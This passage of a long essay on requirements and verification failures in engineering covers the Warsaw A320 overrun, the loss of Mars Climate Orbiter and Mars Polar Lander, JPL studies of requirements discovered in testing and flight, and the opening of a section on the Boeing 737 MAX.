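Leyman also estimates that when the nose wheel touched, at 149 knots, lift was still supporting 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of about 58.9 tonnes, which left about 9.3 on the ground. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 for each. So even a landing with the wings level would have meant a delay of about four seconds, until the aircraft had slowed to roughly 143 knots.

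The pilots' manual did not distinguish between landing and meeting the computer's conditions. It said the spoilers would extend at "MLG touch down" (main landing gear touchdown). Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, recommends separate names for a condition in the world and the computer's reading of it, such as "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown", because the two can differ. The Main Commission concluded that the bounce of the right landing gear misled the crew into thinking both sides were down. The crew braked and selected reverse thrust as if the landing were complete.

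### The causes the report named

The Main Commission attributed the accident to "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" after the windshear warning. It added that those actions were also affected by design features that limited the use of the brakes and by a manual with too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing.

The commission found that the crew had switched off the weather radar once they could see the airport. Their instruments showed the tailwind, and they talked about the changing wind, but they did not act on it or work out whether the runway was long enough for their speed. After the late touchdown they could still have taken off again, and the commission thought they should have.

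Leyman's calculations show that several of these factors mattered. Under the actual conditions, the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop. Removing only the braking delay reduces this to 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. Limiting the speed at 50 feet to 20 knots above the reference speed gives 2,700 metres. (Leyman's discussion attributes a stop in 2,510 metres to a different braking logic, but in the table that figure also depends on removing the aquaplaning.) Without aquaplaning, the brakes would also have come on sooner, and Leyman puts the distance at around 2,350 metres.

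The figures can be used to blame the software, the pilots or the rain. Leyman concludes that all three were potential causes and that there is little use in trying to isolate one. The embankment arguably contributed too, at least to the severity of the accident. The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed only about another 310 metres beyond the runway to stop, and noted that the published description of the airport did not mention the embankment, but it did not list the embankment among the causes.

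### Why a looser condition is not enough

Enabling the reversers as soon as either main leg is compressed would have helped at Warsaw, but a single faulty signal could then enable them in the air.

Lauda Air Flight 004 showed how dangerous reverse thrust can be in flight. On 26 May 1991, a thrust reverser on the Boeing 767 deployed while the aircraft was climbing away from Bangkok. The pilots lost control, the aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died. Nobody had selected reverse thrust, and investigators never established exactly why the reverser deployed. The accident is not evidence of a fault in any particular landing condition.

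As a simple model of the trade-off, suppose that each leg's signal wrongly indicates "ground" on one flight in 1,000 and "air" after one landing in 1,000, and that the two legs' errors are independent.

| Condition for reverse thrust | Wrongly enabled in the air | Wrongly withheld on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Both legs compressed | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Either leg compressed | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

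The numbers are invented, and real errors are not independent, since a fast landing reduces the load on both legs at once. But changing "both" to "either" still reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. For reverse thrust, requiring both is easy to defend. The landing distances in the A320's manual already assumed that pilots would not use reverse thrust, so an aircraft that lands within its limits should be able to stop without it. Reversing an engine in flight may cause a crash.

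Designers face a similar choice with spoilers, because an aircraft that bounces off the runway still needs its lift. Xiao (2012), in *Research of Auto-extension Logic of Ground Spoiler in Civil Aircraft*, compared the rules for automatic spoiler extension on seven types of airliner and used the A320 to examine overruns and bounced landings.

The commission asked Airbus to consider letting crews override the conditions in an emergency. An override would have helped these pilots, but it would rely on the crew's judgement of whether the plane had landed, and these pilots were wrong about whether the left landing gear had touched down.

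### What changed afterwards

Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa first advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, which reduces the tendency to float. Airbus then changed the spoilers. Its service bulletin for the change is dated 16 January 1995, according to the Australian directive *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (CASA, 1997). The French authorities made the change mandatory in August 1996 through GSAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996). The FAA, the American regulator, proposed requiring it in December 1997, citing possible delays in braking after landings in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways, and issued its final rule two months later.

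Phased lift dumping lets the spoilers extend partway when only one main leg is compressed. This removes some of the lift, so more of the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. The second shock absorber then compresses sooner, which allows the spoilers to extend fully. Airbus avoided much of the trade-off by having the aircraft take a limited action on weak evidence of a landing, which helps make the original assumption true. Leyman understood that the wings would keep enough lift for the pilots to abandon the landing safely.

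Other assumptions remained. EASA (2008) circulated a revision to the A320 family's manual warning that the ground spoilers would not extend at touchdown if a pilot had left either thrust lever above idle. Airbus' *Flight Ops* describes a newer system that helps crews prevent runway overruns, which the company introduced on the A380 in 2009 and later brought to the A320 family. Several regulators now require overrun warnings on aircraft delivered from 2026.

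### Which check failed

The braking systems met their specification, so the first of Easterbrook's checks passed. The second also passed, because the specification would have produced the right behaviour if a landed aircraft always had enough weight on both legs. The requirement was sound, provided it included having reverse thrust on the ground. The fourth check failed because the domain assumption about weight on both legs was false.

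Airbus could reply that the assumption was true of an aircraft flown within the limits. Leyman calculated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed an extra 15 knots, which left a margin of 8, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left only 3 for gusts. That looks like an interface gap between the manufacturer and the airline. The crew then exceeded even Lufthansa's limit. If the argument for safety relied on pilots keeping within 15 knots, that was also a domain assumption, and it was false too.

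To expose this problem, somebody had to ask whether an aircraft could be rolling down a runway with less than 6.3 tonnes on one of its main landing gear legs. An engineer who knew the aircraft's weight, its speed and the lift from its wings could have answered that before the accident. Checking whether the goal was right would not have exposed the problem, since nobody wanted reverse thrust in the air or objected to it on the runway. Comparing the software with its specification would not have exposed it either.

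## The two Mars spacecraft lost in 1999: errors at the interfaces

NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in 1999. The cause, certain for one and probable for the other, was that people on one side of an interface misunderstood what was coming from the other side. In both cases somebody on the project had the right information, whereas the designers at Warsaw had a false belief about how a landed aircraft behaves.

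The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which manages NASA's Mars missions, ran the two spacecraft as a single project. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built both and operated them from Denver. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) put the cost of the pair at about $190 million, slightly less than Mars Pathfinder alone had cost, and judged the project at least 30% underfunded.

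### Pound-seconds in the thruster file

Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth on 11 December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from the second spacecraft, a lander. Flywheels controlled its orientation. Sunlight pressing on its single, off-centre solar panel made momentum build up in the wheels, so from time to time the spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove this momentum. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators at JPL had to include those pushes when they calculated its path.

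The navigators took the thrusters' pushes from a file, and NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how that file was produced and used. After a firing, the spacecraft sent data to the ground, where a program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") calculated the impulse from each thruster (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to the file. JPL's navigation software then read the file. A written Software Interface Specification set the file's format and required impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-seconds.

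A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. If a firing delivered 4.45 newton-seconds, SM_FORCES would write 1, for one pound-second, and the navigation software would read it as one newton-second. The navigators' model therefore included only about 22% of each push.

The mistake about units caused a larger error because the orbiter had to fire its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had planned for. They had assumed it was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical panels. Engineers had intended to turn the orbiter through 180 degrees every day so that the effect of sunlight would cancel out. They later decided the daily turn was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators what this meant for the trajectory. If the firings had been as rare as the navigators expected, and no larger, the same mistake would have caused perhaps a tenth of the error.

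### The warnings before arrival

For the first four months, formatting errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation made the files unusable. Instead, the contractor e-mailed the navigators when a firing was taking place, and they estimated its effect themselves. Usable files arrived in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that they understated the effect of the firings.

The navigators had trouble measuring how much the thrusters had changed the orbiter's path. They tracked the orbiter by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows how fast a spacecraft is moving towards or away from Earth. The thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line, so the Doppler shift showed little of their effect. They also pushed mostly at right angles to the flight path, which is why the error brought the orbiter in too low over Mars.

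The software on board the orbiter also made the same calculation, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem. Comparing them with the file would have been even simpler, since the two sets of numbers differed by a factor of 4.45, which many engineers would recognise.

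When the navigators found conflicts in the data, they tried to resolve them by e-mail. JPL had a formal procedure for reporting anomalies, but some of the team did not know what it was for, and the problem went unresolved. In the last weeks, the estimated altitude of the orbiter's first closest approach to Mars kept falling.

| When navigators made the estimate | Height above Mars |
|---|---|
| 8 September, planning the last scheduled course correction | 226 km |
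| The week after that correction | 150–170 km |
| 23 September, an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with corrected thruster data | 57 km |

Engineers believed that the orbiter could survive at altitudes down to 80 km, so even the last estimate before arrival seemed to leave a margin of 30 km. But the estimate had dropped by more than 100 km in about two weeks without explanation, which was a reason to distrust the latest figure too. Calculations that used only the Doppler data had consistently put the path closer to the planet than the others, and nobody had resolved that discrepancy. The team discussed an emergency course correction shortly before arrival, but they had not prepared or tested one, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time for it.

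The orbiter passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and nobody heard from it again. Engineers found the mistake in the units six days later.

### A specification that nobody tested against

JPL announced in its first public explanation, *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, that one team had used English units and the other metric. The project had specified the units in writing, so the mismatch was not a case of two groups with different habits never discussing the matter. The navigators relied on the specification, but SM_FORCES did not comply with it. This is a verification failure because it fails the first of Easterbrook's four checks, whether the program satisfies its specification.

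A small test could have caught the error. If the developers had simulated a thruster pushing with one newton for one second, SM_FORCES would have written about 0.22 to the file instead of the 1 that the specification required. NASA found that the developers had not properly used the specification when they wrote and tested the program. It also found no sign of an end-to-end test of the ground software.

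The same investigation board gave more reasons in its second report, which NASA (2000) released the following March. The development team was inexperienced, and nobody had identified the program as critical to the mission, although the navigators depended on its output. Checks on the individual module had also missed the error. A tester who works out the expected answers in pounds will pass a program that writes pounds, so the expected answers have to be based on the specification.

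A NASA press release quoted an official as saying that "the problem here was not the error", and blaming the checks that should have detected it. That seems right, since people will always make mistakes with units. But if checks should have caught the orbiter's famous unit error, it is a poor example of a failure that validation and verification leave out. The cancelled daily turn is a better example. The engineers who dropped the turn had information about the spacecraft that never reached the navigators, who went on expecting few thruster firings. The investigators cite no document that anyone breached in this case.

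### What investigators could know about the lander

Mars Polar Lander arrived on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after the orbiter. Its signal stopped on schedule as it turned to enter the atmosphere, and never returned. The project had decided to pay only for things that directly helped the spacecraft land, so it had left out any means of sending data during the descent. Every account of what happened after the signal stopped is therefore an inference.

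JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000) considered 33 possible failures and classed seven as plausible, including a loss of control and a landing on ground that was too rough or steep. It named another of the seven, an early shutdown of the descent engines, as the most probable cause. The review board had "little doubt" about this but acknowledged that it had no flight data to support it. Its chairman gave the same caveat in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (Casani, 2000). NASA's independent assessment team said that nobody can know whether the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, but that if it did, they almost certainly shut down too soon.

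Two small probes that travelled with the lander also vanished, and investigators never settled on a probable cause. A single fault could have destroyed all three, such as a failure to separate from the stage that carried them to Mars. JPL thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Engineers did confirm the flaw in the landing software, however, by producing the early shutdown on the ground with the similar lander planned for 2001.

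### How the engines could stop at 40 metres

The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. JPL used the code to work out the following sequence.

1. About 1,500 metres up, with the lander still hanging from its parachute, the legs unfold. The jolt makes a sensor signal contact for a few milliseconds.
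2. If the false signal spans two readings in a row, the software sets a stored flag for that leg to "true", meaning touchdown.
3. The signal dies away, but the flag stays true because no instruction resets it.
4. About a minute later, the radar detects that the lander is 40 metres up. The software now checks for broken sensors by looking at each one's two latest readings. The sensor correctly shows no contact, so it passes.
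5. The software enables the shutdown command. It has a flag set to true and a sensor marked as good, so it stops the engines.

At that height the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after a fall of 40 metres it would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

instead of the planned 2.4.

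Step 2 depends on how long the false signal lasts. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot span two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always will. For lengths in between, the result depends on when the signal starts relative to the readings. If that timing is random, a 16-millisecond signal has a 60% chance of spanning two.

Engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The false touchdown signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second, so each test produced at least one that was long enough for the software to register. The software would stop the engines if any sensor it had marked as good sent such a signal. The designers chose this rule so that the engines would still stop if the sensor on the first leg to touch down was dead, but it also made a false alarm more likely. If each leg independently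 had an even chance of a long enough signal, the chance of at least one would be seven in eight. Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors tripped in four of five tests on the 2001 lander.

The fix for the 2001 lander was one line of code that resets the flag to "false" before the software compares each new pair of readings.

### The half of a requirement that reached the programmers

The project's engineers had foreseen that a sensor might give a false reading. Under their requirements for the whole system, the software was to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This would keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes had caused trouble on other missions. However, the software was not to "use" the readings until the lander had come down to 12 metres, a height the project later raised to 40.

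When engineers turned the system requirements into software requirements, they kept the substance of the first rule but left out the second. The programmers' instructions therefore required reading the sensors throughout the descent, which exposed the software to the false signals, but omitted the condition meant to protect it from them.

In the satisfaction argument, the requirement, R, is that the engines do not stop before touchdown. The software as built would stop them below 40 metres if any good sensor had given two positive readings in a row at any time since monitoring began. That specification guarantees R only if no such pair of readings occurs before touchdown, but unfolding the legs produces one. If the software counted only readings taken below 40 metres, the argument would need only the assumption that no false pair occurs in the last few seconds, long after the jolt from the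 legs is over. Omitting this condition from the specification therefore made the argument depend on a stronger assumption about the sensors. Nobody wrote that assumption down, so the people who had tested the sensors could not object to it.

Copying one more sentence might not have saved the lander. JPL writes only that the omission may have led the programmers astray. The sentence does not mention false signals, and "use" is ambiguous. Above 40 metres, the software stored the results of its readings but did not act on them. A programmer could therefore have read the sentence, blocked the shutdown command until the lander reached 40 metres, and believed that the job was done. The programmers needed either to know that the legs would cause false signals when they unfolded or to have an explicit instruction to discard everything from before 40 metres. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001),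 neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for anyone to verify that the system was immune to brief false signals, although engineers knew that the sensors produced them.

Whether the program violated its requirements depends on which document it is judged against. It met the software requirements, which called for a landing event after two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor and set no limit on how old the readings could be. JPL's report also describes the software as "not properly implemented", which is fair if the standard is what the system's engineers intended.

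### Why testing missed it

On 16 June 1997, engineers unfolded a leg in a component test and recorded the false signal, but did not recognise its importance. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code in a formal walkthrough without the engineer responsible for the sensors. JPL thought this engineer would probably have known about the signals and could have told the programmers.

The best opportunity came a year later, on 4 June 1998, when a team unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. Because of an error in a drawing, the sensors had been wired wrongly and the software received nothing from them. The technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and the software did not respond. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, which confirmed that the software registered a real touchdown. But they did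 not unfold the legs again, so they did not test whether it would ignore a false one.

Another test gave false reassurance. Engineers simulated a sensor stuck in the "on" position, and the software correctly marked it as bad and ignored it. The software makes this check when the lander reaches 40 metres, so it catches a stuck sensor, which is still on, but misses one that was on for 20 milliseconds a minute earlier.

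After the loss of the orbiter, JPL gathered more than 50 senior specialists to list the ways the landing could fail. Their list included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin explained how the software worked and how the company had tested it, which left the specialists with no concerns. They issued their final report two days before the landing.

Engineers found the flaw by accident. During a test on the 2001 lander, one of them pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. The engines shut down prematurely later in the test, and the investigation led to the missing line.

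JPL also reports that many of the developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one person. The board thought this had led to a breakdown in communication between groups.

### What counts as an interface gap

Both losses involved a misunderstanding at an interface. The navigators assumed a number was in newton-seconds when it was in pound-seconds, and the programmers treated two positive readings as a landing, although a leg unfolding could also produce them.

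The orbiter's interface was breached. A correct document existed, and anyone who compared the file with it would have found the mistake. The lander's interface was unstated, in that no document for the software described how the signal behaved when the legs unfolded. A tester could have gone through the software requirements line by line and passed the program. Nothing on the lander had to break, either. NASA notes that sensors on moving parts commonly give spurious signals, so this one was behaving normally. (The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has built a theory around accidents of this kind, in which no component fails.)

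Verification could have found the omission in the lander's software requirements. Boehm's longer definition of verification covers the step from system requirements to software requirements, and anyone who compared the two would have seen that a sentence was missing. JPL's investigators later made that comparison, and Easterbrook (2005) reproduces it for students in *Bugs in the Space Program*. But the missing sentence didn't mention false signals, and a programmer could have misread it even if it had been restored. To make the program safe, somebody still had to ask whether the sensors could report a touchdown that had not happened, and that question belongs to the fourth check, on domain assumptions.

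The term "interface gap" becomes less useful if it covers every breakdown in communication. It is better kept for cases where one can name what crossed the interface, such as a number, a signal or a sentence in a requirement, and say what each side took it to mean. The assessment team for NASA also applied the word "interface" to the relationship between NASA's headquarters and JPL, which it found highly ineffective. Headquarters believed it was setting objectives and constraints, but JPL understood them as fixed mandates on cost and schedule. JPL presented a positive image to its customer, and headquarters took that for agreement. The team concluded that this misunderstanding contributed to both losses by leaving the project with too little margin, but correcting it would not have shown any engineer which line of code to change. Understaffing, poor training and unfiled anomaly reports make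 interface gaps more likely and harder to find, but they are not themselves interface gaps.

An interface gap can also overlap with a misread environment, as it did on the lander. The programmers held a false domain assumption about the sensors, just as the A320's designers held one about the weight on its landing gear. Finding the A320's mistake would have required working out how an aircraft might behave in conditions its designers had not allowed for, but the lander's programmers could have learned about the false signal by asking the engineers who tested the legs, who had already recorded it.

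## Voyager, Galileo and later spacecraft: requirements discovered in testing and flight

The programmers of the Mars Polar Lander worked from a document that left out a condition the spacecraft needed. Six years before the lander was lost, Robyn Lutz of JPL had found that missing and misunderstood requirements led to many of the most dangerous software errors on two older JPL projects, Voyager and Galileo. She later extended the work with her colleague Inés Carmen Mikulski. Their counts help show how often engineers discover a requirement late and whether they could have discovered it sooner.

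### Errors found before launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 software errors from Voyager, which launched two probes to the outer planets in 1977, and Galileo, which left for Jupiter in 1989. Engineers had found the errors during integration and system testing. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors, 54% of the total, as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. The spacecraft carried no crew, so the potential harm was mostly to the mission.

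Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the weakness in the process that made the mistake more likely. For the Polar Lander, the fault might be that the program never reset a flag, the human mistake that the programmers did not know about the false signal, and the process weakness that the sensor engineer was not at the code review.

The safety-related program faults fell into four groups:

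- **Behavioural faults:** the software performed a required function incorrectly. These made up 52% of the safety-related faults on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- **Operating faults:** the software omitted a required operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable.
- **Conditional faults:** the software used a wrong value for a condition or limit. Of all the conditional faults, 73% were safety-related.
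- **Interface faults:** the software interacted incorrectly with another component.

For behavioural, operating and conditional faults alike, Lutz found that the main human mistake was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, though this first step alone might suggest that careless programming caused about half of the safety-related faults. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, a requirement was missing altogether. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and people outside it, often between programmers and systems engineers. Lutz traced these faults to undocumented hardware behaviour and to interfaces that nobody had adequately identified or understood.

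The two leading causes of safety-related errors were mismatches between the documented requirements and those the spacecraft needed, and misunderstandings of the software's interface with the rest of the system. A textbook chapter, Packt's *Real-World Interfacing*, gives a combined figure of 44% for misunderstood interface requirements and a lack of detailed requirements for robustness, the ability to cope with abnormal conditions.

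Lutz and Mikulski describe examples of both causes from later JPL projects in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*. While testing a pair of Mars rovers, engineers learned that one component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement, but nobody had made this a requirement. On a spacecraft already in flight, the word "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover, but somebody understandably took it to mean something else, which led to a defect.

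Lutz also cited Nancy Leveson's 1991 list of assumptions about control systems that often turn out to be false. One was that engineers can realistically predict the conditions in which software will run, including transients, or brief false signals. The jolt from the Polar Lander's legs produced such a signal in 1999.

### How far the result extends

Other investigators have also found that coding errors cause a small share of the serious failures. In a NASA (2013) article, an engineer describes a review of recent spacecraft developments that found 130 root causes of problems. Most came from a poor understanding of what a function or interface required or how it was designed, not from coding errors. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all in aerospace, and attributed ten to poor programming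 or traditional computer-science problems.

A 2016 presentation on NASA's website reports a different pattern. In the software change requests it covers, the most common types of fault were coding, requirements and data problems. Coding, interface and integration faults together were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common.

Part of the difference comes from what each investigator counted. Lutz's main result concerns safety-related errors, and Lutz found that other errors more often began in the design phase. A count of every change request will include many problems that could never have endangered a mission. The investigators also grouped errors differently. The 2016 presentation puts interface faults with coding, while the engineer in the 2013 article puts misunderstood interfaces with misunderstood requirements, so an interface fault like the Polar Lander's could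 support either conclusion. Lutz's study is good evidence that dangerous errors tend to start in requirements and interfaces, but not that most software errors do.

It also covers only errors that testing caught. To learn what testing misses, one has to look at spacecraft in flight.

### Surprises during testing

JPL's engineers file an anomaly report when a system does something they did not expect, whether or not it turns out to be a defect. The report describes the problem, the later analysis and any action taken in response. These reports are useful for studying requirements because the unexpected behavior may come from a bug, a gap in the requirements or only a gap in the tester's understanding.

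Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, analysed 463 reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in January 2004. An earlier sample of 326 gave similar results. They compared these with 189 reports from seven spacecraft in flight, covering only the problems that projects had ranked as most critical. For the earlier sample and the flight reports, each researcher classified every report, and the two discussed any differences until they agreed. The reports that involved discovering something about a requirement divided as follows.

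| What people discovered, and the response | Rovers in testing | Spacecraft in flight |
|---|---|---|
| A new requirement: engineers changed the software | 46 | 11 |
| A new requirement: engineers changed an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding of an existing requirement: engineers improved the documents | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding that could recur: engineers changed nothing | 26 | 4 |
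| Total | 80 of 463 | 25 of 189 |

The totals are 17% and 13%, but the difference means little because the test reports, unlike the flight reports, include minor problems.

Many of the 46 new requirements concerned timing or starting conditions, where one part of the software depended on another part or on the hardware. For example, the software had to switch a reset mechanism back on during a reboot. Requirements like this fit the idea of an emergent requirement well, because the dependencies are easy to overlook until someone runs the parts together.

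In other cases, the software behaved correctly but testers misunderstood it. One tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off, expecting it to reject them, but they took effect when the unit restarted, as the specification required. Another thought a data channel reported a counter's current value, when it actually reported the highest value the counter had reached, so resetting the counter did not change the reading. Lutz and Mikulski thought both mistakes were reasonable and warned that an operator could make them in flight, where late commands might do serious damage. Checking the software against its requirements would not remove that danger, because the mistake is in how people understand the software.

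New procedures carry a similar risk. One spacecraft repeated a manoeuvre to lower its orbit because operators had loaded software into a part of the memory that was already active. Engineers left the software unchanged and added a rule to prevent this. In the terms of the satisfaction argument, they kept the specification and added the domain assumption that operators will follow the rule. Several flight reports described procedures that people had not followed, so this assumption is sometimes false. It also becomes less reliable over a long mission, as the people who know the reason for the rule leave. Lutz and Mikulski recommend changing the software instead when a mistake would have severe consequences.

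### Changes after launch

An earlier paper by Lutz and Mikulski (2003), *Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution*, looks more closely at the 189 flight reports. The seven spacecraft were Galileo, Mars Global Surveyor, Cassini, Deep Space 1, Stardust and the two that NASA lost at Mars in 1999. Engineers routinely send new software to a spacecraft before each phase of its mission, and *Software Engineering for Space Exploration* describes these updates as planned. Lutz and Mikulski excluded these and considered only unplanned changes that followed a critical anomaly.

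Of the 189 anomalies, 145 led to changes outside the onboard software, such as in ground software, procedures or documents. The other 44 concerned the onboard software. Of those 44, engineers changed only the code in 15 cases and changed the design without changing a requirement in nine. Eleven led to new requirements. The remaining nine included two faulty patches, one fix that a project decided it could not afford, and five cases without enough information to classify.

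In all eleven cases, engineers added a requirement for something the software had not previously had to handle, rather than correcting a requirement that had been wrong. Lutz and Mikulski had not expected this.

Seven of the additions dealt with rare events. Three involved overflows, including one in which both units of a redundant pair failed and the resulting messages filled a queue until the computer restarted. In a fourth case, the software requested data just as they became unavailable, and its components lost synchronization. An unforeseen sequence of events led the software to use obsolete data, and an unusual combination of circumstances caused it to follow an unexpected path through the code. The seventh addition followed an outflow of debris that temporarily prevented a spacecraft from determining its position.

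The other four additions compensated for hardware problems. A damaged solar panel could not unfold as planned. A thruster made one spacecraft rotate unexpectedly whenever it fired. An antenna caused noise in nearby sensors, and the software kept resetting components in response to the false readings. In the fourth case, protective software had switched off a failed component. Engineers then realised that if its two backups failed in a worse way, the software would need to be able to switch the first one back on.

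Lutz and Mikulski suggest that few wrong requirements reach space because testing removes them. This is plausible, since an ordinary test has a good chance of exposing a requirement that is wrong about something the spacecraft does every day. But if the requirements omit what to do when two units fail together, a test exposes the omission only if someone thinks to simulate that failure, and anyone who had thought of it would probably have written the requirement.

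The result still needs some caution because eleven is a small sample. Even if one requirement change in five were really a correction, a sample of eleven would contain no corrections about 9% of the time, and the five unclassified cases could include one. Lutz and Mikulski also classified the anomalies largely by what engineers changed, and the same change can often count as either an addition or a correction. Suppose the software has a rule to reset any component that gives an abnormal reading. If noise makes that rule harmful, engineers may add a requirement to filter out the noise, but this could equally count as correcting the original rule.

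Lutz and Mikulski appear to have classified one anomaly differently in two papers. In the earlier paper, they checked whether any of the 145 other changes concealed a problem with the flight software's requirements. Six involved trouble with that software, but they judged that none would have changed its requirements. One of the six led to a procedure for recovering commands lost in a software crash. In a later paper, they count what appears to be the same anomaly as the discovery of a new requirement. Both classifications are defensible, since the operators needed their commands back and the software's own requirements stayed the same, but the choice between them changes the totals.

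All the spacecraft belonged to JPL, and both researchers worked there, though neither tested nor operated the spacecraft they studied. The evidence also depends on people filing reports, which the Mars Climate Orbiter's team did not always do. The database may therefore be least complete on communication failures like the one that helped destroy that spacecraft.

### New requirements or new knowledge

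Lutz and Mikulski borrow two terms from earlier work on how requirements change. A "mutable" requirement changes because the environment does, while an "emergent" one appears because people understand the possible situations better. They note that some of their cases fit both descriptions. All eleven are emergent in the broader sense that they became apparent only in flight, but this leaves open whether anything had changed other than the engineers' knowledge.

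In eight of the eleven cases, the problem seems to have been present at launch, and later circumstances revealed it. The queue could already overflow if both units failed, and the sensors were presumably already close enough to the antenna to pick up noise. The other three cases involved changes after launch. The damaged solar panel and the failed component created new needs, and the debris was a new event outside the software.

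Lutz and Mikulski use "requirement" for what the software must do, which Jackson and Zave would call a specification. In the debris case, the requirement in Jackson and Zave's sense was presumably that the spacecraft should be able to work out where it was, and everyone had known that from the start. The engineers had assumed that nothing would block the spacecraft's view for long. When this domain assumption proved false, they changed the specification so that the original requirement would still hold. The failure was therefore one of Easterbrook's fourth check, on assumptions, rather than the third, on requirements.

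Much the same is true of the noisy sensors and the damaged panel. None of the eleven clearly involves anyone wanting something new from the mission, the way Easterbrook's user does after seeing a prototype. Much of what engineers call requirements discovery is therefore learning that they had misunderstood the environment, if the environment includes the spacecraft's own hardware.

### When "missing" is hindsight

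Some requirements discovered in flight are hard to call missing, because that suggests somebody should have written them down earlier. Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the sensor it used to determine its orientation, in November 1999, and engineers reprogrammed the on-board camera to replace it. After Galileo's main antenna failed to open, engineers gave one of its computers new compression software to reduce the loss of scientific data. Both changes were much larger than any of the eleven. A designer could in principle have required Deep Space 1's camera to double as a star tracker from the beginning. But to catch every such requirement in advance, the designers would have had to plan for each combination of working and broken parts, and then build and test software that would almost never run.

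Lutz and Mikulski accept much of this objection. They say the missing requirements were hard to find because these involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances, and they doubt that developers could easily change their methods to prevent such surprises. But they think more thorough analysis of hazards and unlikely failures would be worthwhile on critical systems, since rare events prompted seven of the eleven changes. Even if nobody acts on an analysis before launch, engineers can start from it when they have to change the software in flight.

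Prokop and colleagues judged that additional code could have averted the problem in 22 of the 55 incidents, or 40%. They thought the project could not have known about the problem, even with reasonable effort, in nine incidents, all among those 22. That leaves 13 incidents in which they thought the software lacked something its developers could reasonably have foreseen.

The Polar Lander is one of the 13, which is consistent with JPL's engineers having recorded the false signal two years before the landing. In another, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007. The date line is common knowledge, but Prokop doubts that a requirement to allow for it is the realistic remedy, because requirements are seldom that detailed in practice. A test that imitated the actual flight might have been a better way to find the problem.

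Prokop also selected incidents with hindsight, including cases in which someone could or should have written the software differently, so a high share of missing code is not surprising. Prokop acknowledges that judging what counts as reasonable effort is highly subjective. The nine supposedly unforeseeable incidents include the crash of a Tupolev Tu-204 airliner in 2012, which Prokop attributes to unanticipated landing circumstances combined with features of the design. The Warsaw accident had shown 19 years earlier that an aircraft's logic could respond wrongly to an unusual landing, so whether anyone could have foreseen the Tupolev's problem depends partly on whether its designers should have learned from another manufacturer's aircraft.

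## The Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions about pilots and a requirement that changed

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading, and software that was working as designed responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Like the Mars rover team, Boeing's engineers had discovered during testing a requirement they had not planned for, and they extended the software to meet it. But they left much of the earlier safety analysis unchanged, and that analysis assumed pilots would react within seconds.

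### What MCAS did

Boeing built the MAX as a more fuel-efficient successor to its 737 Next Generation (NG). The 737 sits low to the ground, which left no room under the wings for larger engines, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. As a result, the nose tended to rise further when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, adds that pilots in a tight high-speed turn felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back. FAA rules required the force to change smoothly.

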